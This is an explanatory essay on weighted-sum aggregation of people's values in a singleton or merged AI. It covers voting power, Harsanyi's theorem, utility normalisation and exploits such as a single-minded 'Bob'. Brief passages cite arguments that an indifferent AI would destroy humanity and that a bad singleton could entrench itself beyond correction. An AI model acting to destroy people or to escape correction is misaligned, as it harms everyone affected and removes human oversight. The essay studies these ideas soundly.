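# How much one person's values count in the objective of a singleton or merged AI

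## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI that acts on behalf of many people needs a single goal, but those people want different things. The usual proposal in decision theory is to score each possible outcome by multiplying how much each person values it by that person's weight, then adding the results. The AI chooses the outcome with the highest total. With eight billion people and equal weights, any one person supplies one of the eight billion terms in that total. The question is what that person ends up with.

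If an AI's objective gave everyone's values equal weight, each person's would count for about one part in eight billion. The argument is that even this small a share could give a person more than anyone has ever had, because an AI with no rival and a long future would have far more to distribute than any government ever had. The universe within reach of Earth holds enough matter for roughly 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way. Divided evenly among eight billion people, that is two and a half galaxies each, whereas the richest person alive today owns a small part of one planet.

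The even division is an assumption, though, and it causes most of the difficulty. A person's weight is a multiplier in the calculation that chooses an outcome, and it doesn't entitle them to the same fraction of the stars. Depending on what people want, a weight of one eight-billionth can get someone an equal share or nothing at all. Explaining why requires a few ideas from decision theory.

### Utility functions and expected utility

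A utility function assigns a number to every outcome so that a consistent chooser always picks the outcome with the higher number. The forum post *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* gives the example of a universe with three possible states, X, Y and Z, and a person whose utilities for them are 0, 1 and 3. This person likes Z best and X least. The numbers also represent how strong these preferences are, which affects choices involving risk. Offered either Y for certain or a coin toss between X and Z, the person takes the toss, because the average of 0 and 3 is 1.5 and Y is worth 1.

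Doubling every number and subtracting one gives −1, 1 and 5. The coin toss is now worth 2 and Y is worth 1, so the person still takes the toss. The two sets of numbers describe the same preferences, and the person's choices can't distinguish them. Which set is used makes no difference for one person, but it matters a great deal once the AI adds different people's numbers together, because doubling one person's numbers doubles that person's influence on the total.

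The average in the coin toss is an expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's utility multiplied by its probability. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) imagined an AI trying to open an alien safe with a combination lock. Each attempt costs a dollar. The AI values the contents at 3 units and the best other use of the dollar at 2, and it is 90% sure of its guess at the combination. Trying the lock is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2, so the AI pays. If it were only 45% sure, trying the lock would be worth 1.35, and it would keep the dollar.

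Real people's preferences are less orderly than this. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, described someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No assignment of numbers fits circular preferences like these, which behavioural economists have produced in experiments. A formula that includes "each person's utility function" therefore already simplifies people's preferences a little. Yudkowsky thought one could still help someone with circular preferences, for instance by serving the topping they would pick if offered all three.

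### The weighted sum

Written out, the AI's goal is

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where x is an outcome, u₁ is the first person's utility function, w₁ is that person's weight, and n is the number of people. The whole expression is the aggregated objective. The AI works out U for every outcome it could bring about and picks the largest.

For example, Ann and Ben own a plot of land, and an AI decides its use with a weight of 0.7 on Ann's utility and 0.3 on Ben's. Ann wants an orchard and Ben wants a football pitch. Each values having the whole plot at 1 and having none of it at 0. Suppose first that each values half the plot at 0.8, because half an orchard gives more fruit than Ann can eat and Ben is happy enough with five-a-side. Then the orchard scores 0.7, the pitch scores 0.3, and an even split scores 0.8, so the AI splits the land evenly and Ben gets most of what he wanted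 with only 30% of the weight.

Suppose instead that each values half the plot at exactly 0.5. The split now scores 0.5 and the orchard still scores 0.7, so the AI plants trees on the whole plot and Ben gets nothing. His weight is still 0.3. The only change is in how much the second half of the plot adds for someone who already has the first. What a person gets can depend on the same thing when eight billion people are dividing 20 billion galaxies.

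### Singletons and merged AIs

The question is most acute when the AI has no superior and no equal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this situation in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to fend off any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart could each be a singleton. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. In debates about AI, the word usually has a narrower sense, meaning a single decision-maker, such as one AI, that faces no rival able to stop it.

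A singleton is defined as a single top-level decision-maker, whatever its goals. Bostrom wrote that it could contain many independent agents with their own goals, and that a superintelligent one might only keep order in the background. When an ordinary state neglects its people, some of them emigrate, and a better-run neighbour may eventually overtake it. Bostrom pointed out that these correctives would be missing under a bad singleton, which might also be permanently stable. If the singleton is an AI, the weight its objective gives to a person's values might therefore never change.

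A merged AI is one that several agents build jointly to act on a combination of their goals. The idea comes from Wei Dai's post *trade or merge?* (2008), which starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle, enforce contracts, and miss some deals because each side knows things the other does not. They can avoid these costs by merging, but then they face agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and staff pursue ends other than the owners'. Dai thought merging might be much less wasteful for two AIs. They could design a third AI whose utility function is a weighted average of theirs, check the design once while building it, and give it everything they know and own. Dai suggested that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge until a singleton was left.

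Dai added that minds that cannot merge could rewrite themselves to share a common utility function, but they would need a trusted third party to enforce the deal, and there would be none if only two blocs remained. So a merged AI is not necessarily a singleton. A singleton could also arise without a merger if a single developer built it and chose everybody's weights.

Dai's follow-up post on voluntary mergers gives an example of a merged goal. One AI scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another scores the same way for staples. They cannot both succeed. Dai worked out that a merged AI that adds the two functions will put everything into whichever goal has the better chance, even if the advantage is tiny. If that goal is paperclips, the staple-maker gets almost no staples, despite having supplied half of the objective. It is in Ben's position,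 though its weight is larger than Ben's was.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for a goal drawn from everyone is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, summed up as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", among other conditions. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew better, and an AI that follows his volition gives weight to that. CEV applies the same treatment to all of humanity and has the AI act where the corrected wishes agree. In a later summary, Yudkowsky supposed that nearly everyone would want an AI to prevent human extinction, while pizza toppings would remain a matter of taste that the AI should leave alone. CEV has no fixed list of weights, so it isn't a plain weighted sum. It isn't a majority vote either, since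 in the 2004 paper a faint, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10%. How much one person counts under CEV therefore depends on how firmly that person wants something and on who else wants it or objects. Yudkowsky has since said that nobody should try CEV with the first advanced AI they build.

### Where the question was argued

Most of the argument took place on mailing lists, forums and blogs, in two bursts more than a decade apart. Dai's two 2008 posts on the SL4 mailing list raised the question for AIs that combine their goals. Dai (2010), in *Value uncertainty and the singleton scenario*, raised it for people, asking whether an unlikely singleton deserves most of our effort if an individual's prospects under it are at least as good as a one-in-five-billion chance of controlling the universe. A commenter objected that this amounted to assuming "exclusive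 personal title to a trillion galaxies".

The second burst began with humanity as a whole in the position of the minute term. After Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, set out why an AI indifferent to people would destroy them, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the real issue was whether an AI might care about them a tiny amount. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, took up the cost side, likening a request for Earth's sliver of sunlight to asking a billionaire for $77. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares separated two things that are easy to run together: an AI with some humanlike drives, and an AI that holds the full set of human values at a low weight. (A weighted sum with real people's utility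 functions in it describes only an AI of the latter sort.)

In 2026 the discussion turned to property. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, teased well-off Californians who feared ending up with merely a moon while AI shareholders owned galaxies. Simon Lermen (2026), in *On owning galaxies*, doubted that human property rights would outlast superintelligence. That summer the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040. A forum reply, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, disputed its picture of a future in which everyone is rich but some people permanently own vastly more of the cosmos than others. The people in this last exchange were discussing shareholdings rather than weights in an AI's objective, but they were also asking what a very small part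 of a very large total is worth to whoever holds it.

### The order of work

Ann and Ben's plot shows the order in which to analyze such a case. The first step is to choose a measure. In the version where the AI split the land, Ben had 0.3 of the weight, half of the ground and 0.8 of the satisfaction he could have had, and each of these is a fair answer to "how much did Ben count?" The second step is to put the utilities on one scale. In the version where Ben got nothing, tripling his numbers would have turned the orchard into a football pitch, even though neither his preferences nor Ann's had changed. Once the scale is fixed, one can derive the outcome from the weights, as the totals for the plot did. The fourth step is to look for special cases, especially wishes that take so little from everyone else that even a minute weight is enough to decide them. The last step is to judge the result,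 which requires something to compare it with. Two and a half galaxies are far more than anyone owns today, but only about one part in eight billion of what there was to share.

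## Choosing what to measure: weight, share, decisiveness or satisfaction

Besides Ben's weight, his half of the plot and his satisfaction of 0.8, we can measure whether his wishes changed the outcome. They did, because if he had wanted an orchard too, trees would have covered the whole plot.

"How much do my values matter?" can be a question about weight, share, decisiveness or satisfaction. Weight is how much a person's values count in the AI's objective. Share is the fraction of all resources used as the person would wish. A person is decisive if a change in their preference would change the outcome. Satisfaction is how good the outcome is by the person's own utility function, whoever caused it.

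The four measures can give very different results. In the version where the orchard took the whole plot, Ben kept his weight but had no share and no satisfaction. He also wasn't decisive between the two uses, because the AI would have planted the same orchard if he had changed sides.

### Votes and voting power

Voting theorists have worked on the gap between weight and influence since 1946, when Lionel Penrose published the first scientific study of it. In weighted voting, each member of a body has a fixed number of votes, and a proposal passes if the votes for it reach a quota. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) explains that these votes, or weights, are a poor guide to a member's influence.

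A common measure of influence is the Banzhaf index, which the American jurist John Banzhaf worked out in the 1960s without knowing of Penrose's paper. It needs two definitions. A winning coalition is any set of voters with enough votes between them to pass a proposal. A voter is critical to a winning coalition if it would fall short of the quota without them. If cᵢ is the number of coalitions to which voter i is critical, that voter's index is

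βᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

The Mathematics Democracy Institute gives the example of a parliament where parties A and B have 49 seats each, party D has 2, and a bill needs 51 votes. Any two parties can pass it, so the winning coalitions are AB, AD, BD and ABD. Both members of each pair are critical. No party is critical to ABD, because the other two could still pass the bill. That makes six critical places, two for each party, so each has an index of one third, and D has as much power with 2 seats as A or B has with 49.

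The reverse happened in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. In 1958 France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Of the 14 possible winning coalitions, each large country was critical to ten, Belgium and the Netherlands were critical to six each, and Luxembourg was critical to none. The other five members all had an even number of votes, so their votes could never add up to 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the result.

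Felsenthal and Machover also worked out how often each country would be decisive, and how often it would get its way, if every country voted yes or no at random.

| Member | Part of the votes | Banzhaf index | Chance of being decisive | Chance of getting its way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany or Italy (each) | 4/17 (24%) | 10/42 (24%) | 5/16 (31%) | 21/32 (66%) |
| Belgium or the Netherlands (each) | 2/17 (12%) | 6/42 (14%) | 3/16 (19%) | 19/32 (59%) |
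| Luxembourg | 1/17 (6%) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 (50%) |

Luxembourg would have got its way half the time by luck. Penrose removed this luck by doubling the chance of success and subtracting one, which leaves exactly the chance of being decisive. For France that is 2 × 21/32 − 1 = 5/16, and for Luxembourg it is zero. Suppose someone will gain £1 million if a measure passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and has no idea how the members will vote. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that this person should pay up to £312,500 for control of France's vote, and nothing for Luxembourg's.

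The Banzhaf index compares voters only under the same rule. Three equal voters each have an index of one third whether a bill needs a majority or unanimity, but each is decisive half the time under majority rule and a quarter of the time under unanimity. Similarly, equal weights in an AI's objective ensure that nobody counts for more than anybody else, but don't determine how much each person counts.

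Share has a counterpart in this literature too. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed treating a vote as a contest for a prize that the winners divide, and measuring a voter's power by the part of the prize that voter could expect. The sociologist James Coleman objected that the consequences of most decisions can't be divided among the winners. A singleton's plan would contain both kinds of decision. It could give different galaxies to different people, but it couldn't divide Earth's survival among them.

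Luxembourg had more power than the textbooks suggest. According to *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018), it was powerless only in weighted votes on proposals from the European Commission. In the other weighted votes, a measure also needed the support of four of the six countries, so if only the three large ones were in favour, Luxembourg could supply the fourth. It also had close ties with Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three had agreed to vote as a bloc, with any two of them settling the bloc's position, Luxembourg would have been decisive 3/16 of the time, as often as either partner, while still having only one vote.

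Penrose's conversion between success and decisiveness also assumes random voting. Hörner, Mayer and Napel (2025), in *Successful Voting in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings*, pointed out that it fails once voters' preferences are even mildly related, as they usually are. They calculated that about 81% of nearly 800 qualified-majority votes in the EU Council between 2017 and 2024 would have passed even if unanimity had been required. Governments mostly got an outcome they wanted, or would at least accept, even though no single government's vote was likely to be needed.

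Someone can also be decisive and get little out of it. Hörner and colleagues describe three shareholders, with 45%, 35% and 20% of the votes, choosing a chief executive from five candidates. If each votes for their favourite, the largest shareholder's candidate wins, and the other two both rank that candidate last. The smallest shareholder could prevent this by voting for the second shareholder's favourite, but that candidate is only one place higher on the smallest shareholder's list. A series of head-to-head votes would elect the smallest shareholder's first choice, with each shareholder holding the same percentage of the votes as before.

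### The chance that one vote decides an election

Large elections are a familiar example of a tiny weight. A single vote decides a US presidential election only if it breaks a tie in its state and the winner needs that state's electoral votes. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied the probabilities of these two conditions for every state, using forecasts from a week before the 2008 election. They estimated that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result, and that voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance. The forecaster pakremp made the same calculation for 2016, estimating a 4% chance that New Hampshire would be needed and, if it was, a 1 in 40,000 chance of a tie there, which gave a voter in the state a 1 in a million chance of deciding the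 election.

These chances are tiny, but a lot depends on the result. The Monkey Cage (2016), a political science blog, asked readers to suppose that electing the better candidate would be worth $100 to the average American. The total for 300 million people is $30 billion. A 1 in a million chance of producing that benefit is worth $30,000, and even a 1 in 60 million chance is worth $500.

The size of the electorate roughly cancels out of this calculation. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argued in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) that the chance of being decisive falls in proportion to the number of voters, while the total benefit rises in proportion to the population. In their example, a third of the population votes, each candidate is expected to get between 47% and 53% of the vote, and electing the better one is worth $10 to each citizen. A vote then has an expected value to the public of $250,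 whatever the size of the electorate. But the argument applies only to voters who care about other people. With a million voters, someone who stood to gain $10,000 personally from the result would have an expected gain from voting of about eight cents.

The philosopher Jason Brennan had reached a very different figure. He imagined a candidate worth $33 billion to the common good and 122 million voters, each with a 50.5% chance of supporting that candidate. On those assumptions, one more vote was worth about 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰ dollars. In *On the probability of being decisive* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2012), he granted that Gelman's group might be right but complained that they had not shown where the rival calculations went wrong.

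*Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett, 2020) shows that Brennan's model is too sensitive to the assumed vote share to be useful for estimating the chance of a tie. The model treats every vote as an independent toss of the same coin, with a 50.5% chance of going to the candidate. Over 122 million tosses the luck averages out, so under the model the candidate is practically certain to get between 50.4% and 50.6% of the vote. No real forecast is anywhere near that accurate. Changing the 50.5% to exactly 50% raises the value of a vote from almost nothing to over a million dollars.

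*Casting the Decisive Vote* (Ord 2023) gives a safer estimate that doesn't need a model of how people vote. It assumes only that the probabilities of the possible vote shares have a single peak. The peak can't be on both sides of 50%, so on at least one side the probabilities never fall as the result gets closer to a tie. With n other voters, that side covers n/2 possible results, and their probabilities add up to at least p, the underdog's chance of winning. A tie is at least as likely as the average of these results, so the chance of being decisive is at least 2p/n. With a million voters and an underdog with a 10% chance, that is 1 in 5 million. Ord also cites a 1985 election in the Australian state of Victoria, with about 2.5 million voters, in which control of the upper house came down to a single vote.

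Barnett's own bound is higher because he also assumed that when the favourite fails to win a majority, the margin is under ten points at least half the time. The chance of casting a decisive vote is then at least 1 in n if the underdog has at least a 10% chance of winning. A decisive vote only makes or breaks a tie, which a coin toss might settle, so he counted it as half an election. Under these assumptions, voting is worthwhile for a public-spirited person if the better candidate's benefit to the average citizen is more than twice the burden of voting.

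One objection is that officials would never let a one-vote margin stand without a recount. Ord answers that recounts spread the chance of being decisive over many close results, in each of which an extra vote slightly improves a candidate's prospects, so the total hardly changes. Readers of Gelman's post on Ord's argument, *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), objected to the idea of a proven minimum. One pointed out that somebody who knew the count was rigged should put the chance at zero. Gelman agreed that the chance depends on context, citing California, where a tie is far less likely than 1 in 20 million. Ord's formula allows for this, since p is tiny when one candidate is a hopeless underdog.

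Other critics doubt that sensible people should act on chances this small. Barnett replied with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If there were many nuclear reactors with many parts, and engineers ignored every one-in-a-million daily risk, a catastrophe would follow fairly soon. I think this is a good reply to anyone who would ignore tiny chances whatever the stakes, though it doesn't prove that multiplying chances by stakes is always right. The objection that many voters can't tell which candidate is better is harder to answer. Barnett set it aside by assuming a well-informed voter, so his conclusion may not apply to many actual voters.

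### Where an AI differs from an electorate

One vote very rarely changes the result of an election, because it matters only if it tips the count past a threshold. An AI that maximises a weighted sum has no such threshold, and a small weight can affect its plan in other ways.

Suppose eight billion people live in a habitat that can have only one temperature. Each person's utility falls with the square of the distance from their favourite temperature, and everyone has equal weight. Total utility is then highest at the average of all the favourites. If one person's favourite changes from 20 to 28 degrees, the average rises by 8 divided by eight billion, or a billionth of a degree. This person is certain to be decisive, because the change in their favourite changes the temperature, but the effect is too small to make them noticeably more comfortable.

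In other cases the best plan is an extreme, and one person's small weight doesn't change it. Suppose 60% of people want all the galaxies put to one use, 40% want another, and everyone's utility is proportional to the amount of their preferred use. Giving everything to the first use scores 0.6, giving everything to the second scores 0.4, and any mixture scores in between, so the AI gives everything to the first. If one person changes sides, the totals change by one part in eight billion and the plan stays the same. About 800 million people would have to switch before the plan changed.

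The voting comparison works fairly well here because the point where the two totals are equal acts as a threshold, even though nobody wrote one into the objective. Someone who thought each side equally likely to be larger could use Ord's formula to put their chance of being decisive at no less than about 1 in eight billion.

Even then, an AI that adds up utilities takes account of how strongly people care, which a ballot does not record. Suppose the 60% value the second use at 0.9, nearly as much as the first, while the 40% still see no value in the first. The second use then scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.94, against 0.6 for the first, so the AI chooses it and the minority gets everything it wanted.

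An election also offers only one alternative to the vote a person casts. Under an AI, a person could have had countless other preferences, so calling them "decisive" means little without specifying which change in their preferences is being considered. Ben could not have saved any of the plot by wanting an orchard instead of a pitch, but he might have got a bench in the corner if he had wanted only that.

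The two arguments differ most in their purpose. The case for voting is about whether an act is worth the effort, while a person whose values are already in the AI's objective may have nothing to do and simply want to know how things will turn out. Things can turn out well for someone who isn't decisive. A person whose only wish is for Earth to stay habitable will probably be fully satisfied, because nearly everyone else wants the same, but the AI would have kept Earth habitable even if that person had wished for the opposite. The same resources can serve many people at once in this way, so their shares can add up to far more than 100%.

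Satisfaction is the right measure for someone asking what they would get from such an AI. Share is a convenient substitute when people want different things and resources are easier to count than happiness. Decisiveness matters mainly to someone considering trying to change the plan. However, each person's satisfaction is measured in their own units. Ben's 0.8 means that he is four fifths of the way from having no pitch to having the whole plot, but we can't tell from that whether he did better than Ann.

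## Putting everyone's utility on one scale

Ben's 0.8 can be compared with Ann's only on a common scale, and an AI that adds people's utilities needs that scale before it can choose. It isn't obvious that the AI should add utilities, since it could instead multiply them or give priority to whoever is worst off. The main argument for adding is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

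### Harsanyi's theorem

The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* adapts the theorem to an AI that serves a fixed group of people. This version has three premises:

1. Every person, and the AI, maximises the expected value of some utility function.
2. If every person prefers A to B, the AI prefers A to B.
3. There is at least one pair of options on which everyone has the same strict preference.

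The options can be gambles as well as certain outcomes, so the AI maximises a weighted sum of people's utility functions, with the same weights for every choice.

The proof first shows that the AI must be indifferent between A and B whenever everyone else is. It uses a pair C and D where everyone prefers C to D. If a small chance of C is mixed into A, and the same chance of D into B, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI does too, however small the chance. If the AI had strictly preferred B to A, a small enough chance would not have reversed that preference, so it can't have preferred B. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that it can't have preferred A either.

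Each option gives a list of everyone's utilities. If two options have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so the AI values them equally, and its value for any option depends only on that option's list. A coin toss between two options has a list halfway between theirs. Because the AI maximises expected utility, its value for the toss is also halfway between its values for the two options. The same reasoning applies to other odds. The AI's value for an option must therefore be a constant plus a fixed multiple of each person's utility. The constant is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect which one the AI chooses, and dropping it leaves the weighted sum.

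The theorem rules out, for example, an AI that ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. Suppose such an AI has two plans for Ann and Ben's plot. In one, it builds a car park on part of the land, which leaves each of them with a utility of 0.4. In the other, it tosses a coin and gives the winner everything. Both owners prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5, but the AI chooses the car park because the toss is sure to leave someone with 0.

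Varying a person's weight by subject causes a similar problem. A commenter on the post imagined a woman who values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and one for breast cancer at 15, and a man who values them at 100 and 150. If the AI doubles the woman's weight on breast cancer and the man's on prostate cancer, the prostate cancer cure scores 210 and the breast cancer cure 180, even though both people prefer the breast cancer cure.

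The theorem doesn't determine the weights. An AI that gives one person a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 satisfies all three premises, since it never opposes something everybody wants. A stricter second premise, under which the AI also favours any change that helps someone and hurts nobody, excludes weights of zero but allows a weight of one in a trillion. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) adds further axioms to fill this gap.

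### Why a weight needs a scale

Tripling Ben's numbers turned the orchard into a football pitch, and tripling his weight would have done the same. This equivalence holds for any multiplier. For example, if Ben has a weight of 1 and the AI multiplies his utility u by 1,000, his term in the sum becomes 1,000u, just as it would if the AI had kept his old numbers and raised his weight to 1,000.

A promise to give everyone equal weight therefore means little until someone fixes the scale, because equal weights can produce any distribution of influence, depending on the scale chosen. The scale also determines whether there is a "utility monster", a hypothetical person who gets so much more utility from resources than other people do that maximizing the sum would give them everything. The Harsanyi post responds that one can multiply the monster's utility function by a small number. That works, but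 choosing the number means deciding how much the monster should count. By contrast, adding a constant to someone's utilities doesn't change which option is best, because it raises the total for every option equally.

### Range and variance normalisation

Range normalisation sets each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how far the utilities typically lie from that person's average. Calculating the standard deviation requires a probability for each option, and the simplest choice is to give every option the same probability.

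The two methods respond differently to exaggeration. Suppose someone values four options at 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, but claims to value them at 1, 1, 0 and 0. Under range normalisation, the claim raises the second option's lead over the worst from 0.6 to 1 and leaves the first option's lead at 1. Under variance normalisation, it raises the second option's lead from 1.56 to 2 but lowers the first option's from 2.60 to 2, so exaggerating one preference reduces the person's influence on another.

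Range normalisation has a stronger axiomatic case. Peitler and Schlag required that the ranking satisfy the expected-utility axioms, respect unanimous preferences and ignore who holds which preferences. They also limited how far other options could affect it. Depending on that limit, they got one of two rules. Both add up utilities scaled so that each person's worst option is 0 and their best is 1, but one rule considers only the options on offer, while the other considers every option that could conceivably arise.

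The choice of which outcomes to include in the scale can decide whether someone lives or dies. In an example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce, a planner chooses between two policies for five children. Under the first, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale includes only these two options, each of the four healthy children values the first policy at 1 and the second at 0, and the fifth child values them the other way around, so the first policy wins by four to one. If the scale also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the value of the extra toy shrinks to almost nothing and the second policy wins.

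A singleton could bring about almost anything, so its scale might have to include some terrible futures, which would reduce the influence of whoever minds them most. Suppose Ann's utilities run from 0 to 1, and the AI discovers a new option that she values at −9 but nobody else finds unusually bad. Her range is now 10, and rescaling it to 1 shrinks the gap between her old best and worst options from 1 to 0.1. She loses nine tenths of her influence over every other decision, even though nobody intends to choose the new option.

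### Bob, who wants exactly one thing

Variance normalisation has a worse problem. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes Bob, who wants one exact option and finds all the others equally bad. He might want the AI to hand over control immediately to a successor built to his precise design. Unlike Bob, most people have many near-best futures, because small changes to a good world usually leave it good.

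Suppose there are m equally likely options, and Bob values his favourite at 1 and the rest at 0. His average utility is 1/m and his standard deviation is √(m − 1)/m. Dividing by the standard deviation puts his favourite

m/√(m − 1) ≈ √m

above everything else. That is about 10 with 100 options and 1,000 with a million.

We can now add eight billion people whose utilities each span about four standard deviations from worst to best. In the worst case for Bob, they all rank his favourite last and agree on the best option. Choosing his favourite instead of theirs then lowers their total utility by 4 × 8 billion, or 32 billion units. Bob outweighs them all once √m passes 32 billion, which takes about 10²¹ options. An AI arranging galaxies would easily have that many, since 70 separate yes-or-no decisions already produce 2⁷⁰, or 1.2 × 10²¹, different plans.

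Bob alone determines the outcome, even though he has the same nominal weight as everyone else. Range normalisation would put his favourite only 1 above the alternatives, so he would get his way only if everyone else's combined preference against it were less than 1.

The calculation depends on counting every exact plan as a separate and equally likely option. It also requires Bob to be extremely fussy. If he merely wanted a purple moon, and half of all plans included one, those plans would score only 2 higher than the rest. The calculation also assumes that other people's utilities keep roughly the same spread as the list of plans grows.

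One reply is to normalise over a short list of serious proposals. With 10,000 of them, Bob's favourite would score about 100 units above the rest, far too little to outweigh eight billion people. But whoever drew up the list would then have considerable power. Another reply is that nobody is really like Bob. But a rule for eight billion people has to handle very rare minds, and ordinary people could imitate him. Variance normalisation discourages mild exaggeration but greatly rewards someone who claims to care about only one plan. If many people did this, their favourites would all get the same high score, and the choice among them would depend on everyone else's preferences.

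A commenter on *Combining individual preference utility functions* suggested a scale based on random dictatorship, a lottery that picks one person and carries out that person's wishes in full. Each person's best outcome scores 0, and the average result of the lottery scores −1. Bob would almost never win the lottery, so his favourite outcome would score only about 1 point more than the others, and he would lose his advantage. The commenter admitted that the method has "multiple discontinuities", meaning that a tiny change in someone's preferences can change the result sharply.

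Using a statistical measure of spread is less risky when one person is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to weigh several. The post about Bob points out that such a person chooses among far fewer actions than the AI would, and is unlikely to give credence to a theory that aims to make things worse by the other theories' standards. The AI would be weighing the values of billions of people, some of whom will want to hurt others.

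### When some people care about others

A common scale doesn't settle how to treat people who care about each other. Let a be Ann's welfare and b be Ben's. Ben is an egoist, so his utility is b. Ann is an altruist who cares equally about both of them, so hers is (a + b)/2. The sum is

b + (a + b)/2 = 1.5b + 0.5a.

Suppose Ann cares equally about her own welfare and Ben's, while Ben cares only about his own. If an AI maximizes the sum of their utilities with equal weights, Ben's welfare counts three times as much as Ann's, because it gets all of Ben's weight and half of Ann's, while Ann's welfare gets only half of hers. Adjusting the weights doesn't help much, since their welfare counts equally only if Ben's weight is zero.

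Some people see nothing wrong with this. Ann wants Ben to do well, so she is partly satisfied whenever the AI helps him, and an AI that aims to satisfy preferences has no reason to compensate her. The main objection is that this gives people an incentive to become egoists. If Ann became one before the AI recorded her preferences, the sum would be a + b, and her welfare would count twice as much as before. I'm wary of any rule that penalizes people for caring about others, at least if they can anticipate the penalty.

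The problem gets harder when people care about each other's satisfaction as well as their welfare. If two lovers each care only about how satisfied the other is, their utilities must be equal but could be any number. Smaller amounts of concern give a definite answer. Suppose five siblings each value their own lives at full strength and add a tenth of each of the others' utilities, except for the eldest, who adds a fifth. Solving the five equations and summing the utilities gives the eldest's personal wishes 11/12 as much influence as each other sibling's. The AI could prevent feedback between the utilities by counting only concern for the others' personal wishes. The eldest's wishes would then be multiplied by 1.4 and each other sibling's by 1.5, so the eldest would still lose influence by caring more, though slightly less than before.

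*Combining individual preference utility functions* discusses two larger corrections. One is to delete all preferences about other people before adding. This would treat Ann and Ben equally, but it would also delete Ann's wish for strangers to have basic rights, along with most preferences about culture and society. The other is to delete only the wish for others to suffer. In the post's version, this would still allow punishment that deters crime or satisfies a victim's wish for retribution, but not punishment for the sake of abstract justice. This correction leaves Ben's threefold advantage in place, and it is hard to apply consistently because someone who wants higher status than their neighbours also wants their neighbours to have lower status than them.

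### Objections to adding preferences at all

Harsanyi's premises imply the sum, so critics have to reject a premise. Real people often violate the first one, for example by having circular preferences. Defenders of the theorem usually reply that the AI would first work out what people would want if they were consistent. It is less clear what the AI should do when people disagree about facts. Peitler and Schlag cite results by Mongin showing that when people differ in both their probabilities and their tastes, a group preference can't in general respect every unanimous choice and still maximise expected utility. The Harsanyi post's author answered that the AI could use its own, better probabilities. This is a good answer where there is a correct probability to find, but some disagreements may come from different starting assumptions that no evidence can settle.

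Fairness is another difficulty. A commenter on the post imagined two agents like Dai's paperclip-maker and staple-maker, which would otherwise fight, each with a 30% chance of winning. Tossing a coin to choose the AI's goal would give each a 50% chance, whereas an AI certain to make paperclips would leave the staple-maker worse off than a fight. But an expected-utility maximiser can't strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. The agents could toss the coin before building the AI, though the AI would then have no preference for fairness. Fairness matters more if the AI comes from a bargain between parties who could refuse than if a benevolent designer builds it for everyone.

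The theorem also assumes a fixed population. If the AI updated its goal as the population changed, anyone able to create or alter people could steer the AI by doing so. Fixing the population at the start removes that incentive but leaves out anyone born later, except to the extent that people already alive care about them.

The post about Bob raises a more basic objection to any AI that does what a group wants. Dave likes cracking his knuckles, and everyone else wants the AI to turn him into someone who doesn't. An AI that follows the group will alter Dave, who has no real say in the matter. In the post, everyone feels equally strongly, but if the AI adds up utilities, the others can override Dave even if they care far less than he does. If his wish to stay as he is counts for 1, eight billion others can outweigh it by each caring just over one eight-billionth as much. Designers could give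 each person a special say over the AI's goals for them. The post argues that such an AI would no longer be doing what the group wants, which seems right, but a group might well choose to live under that arrangement.

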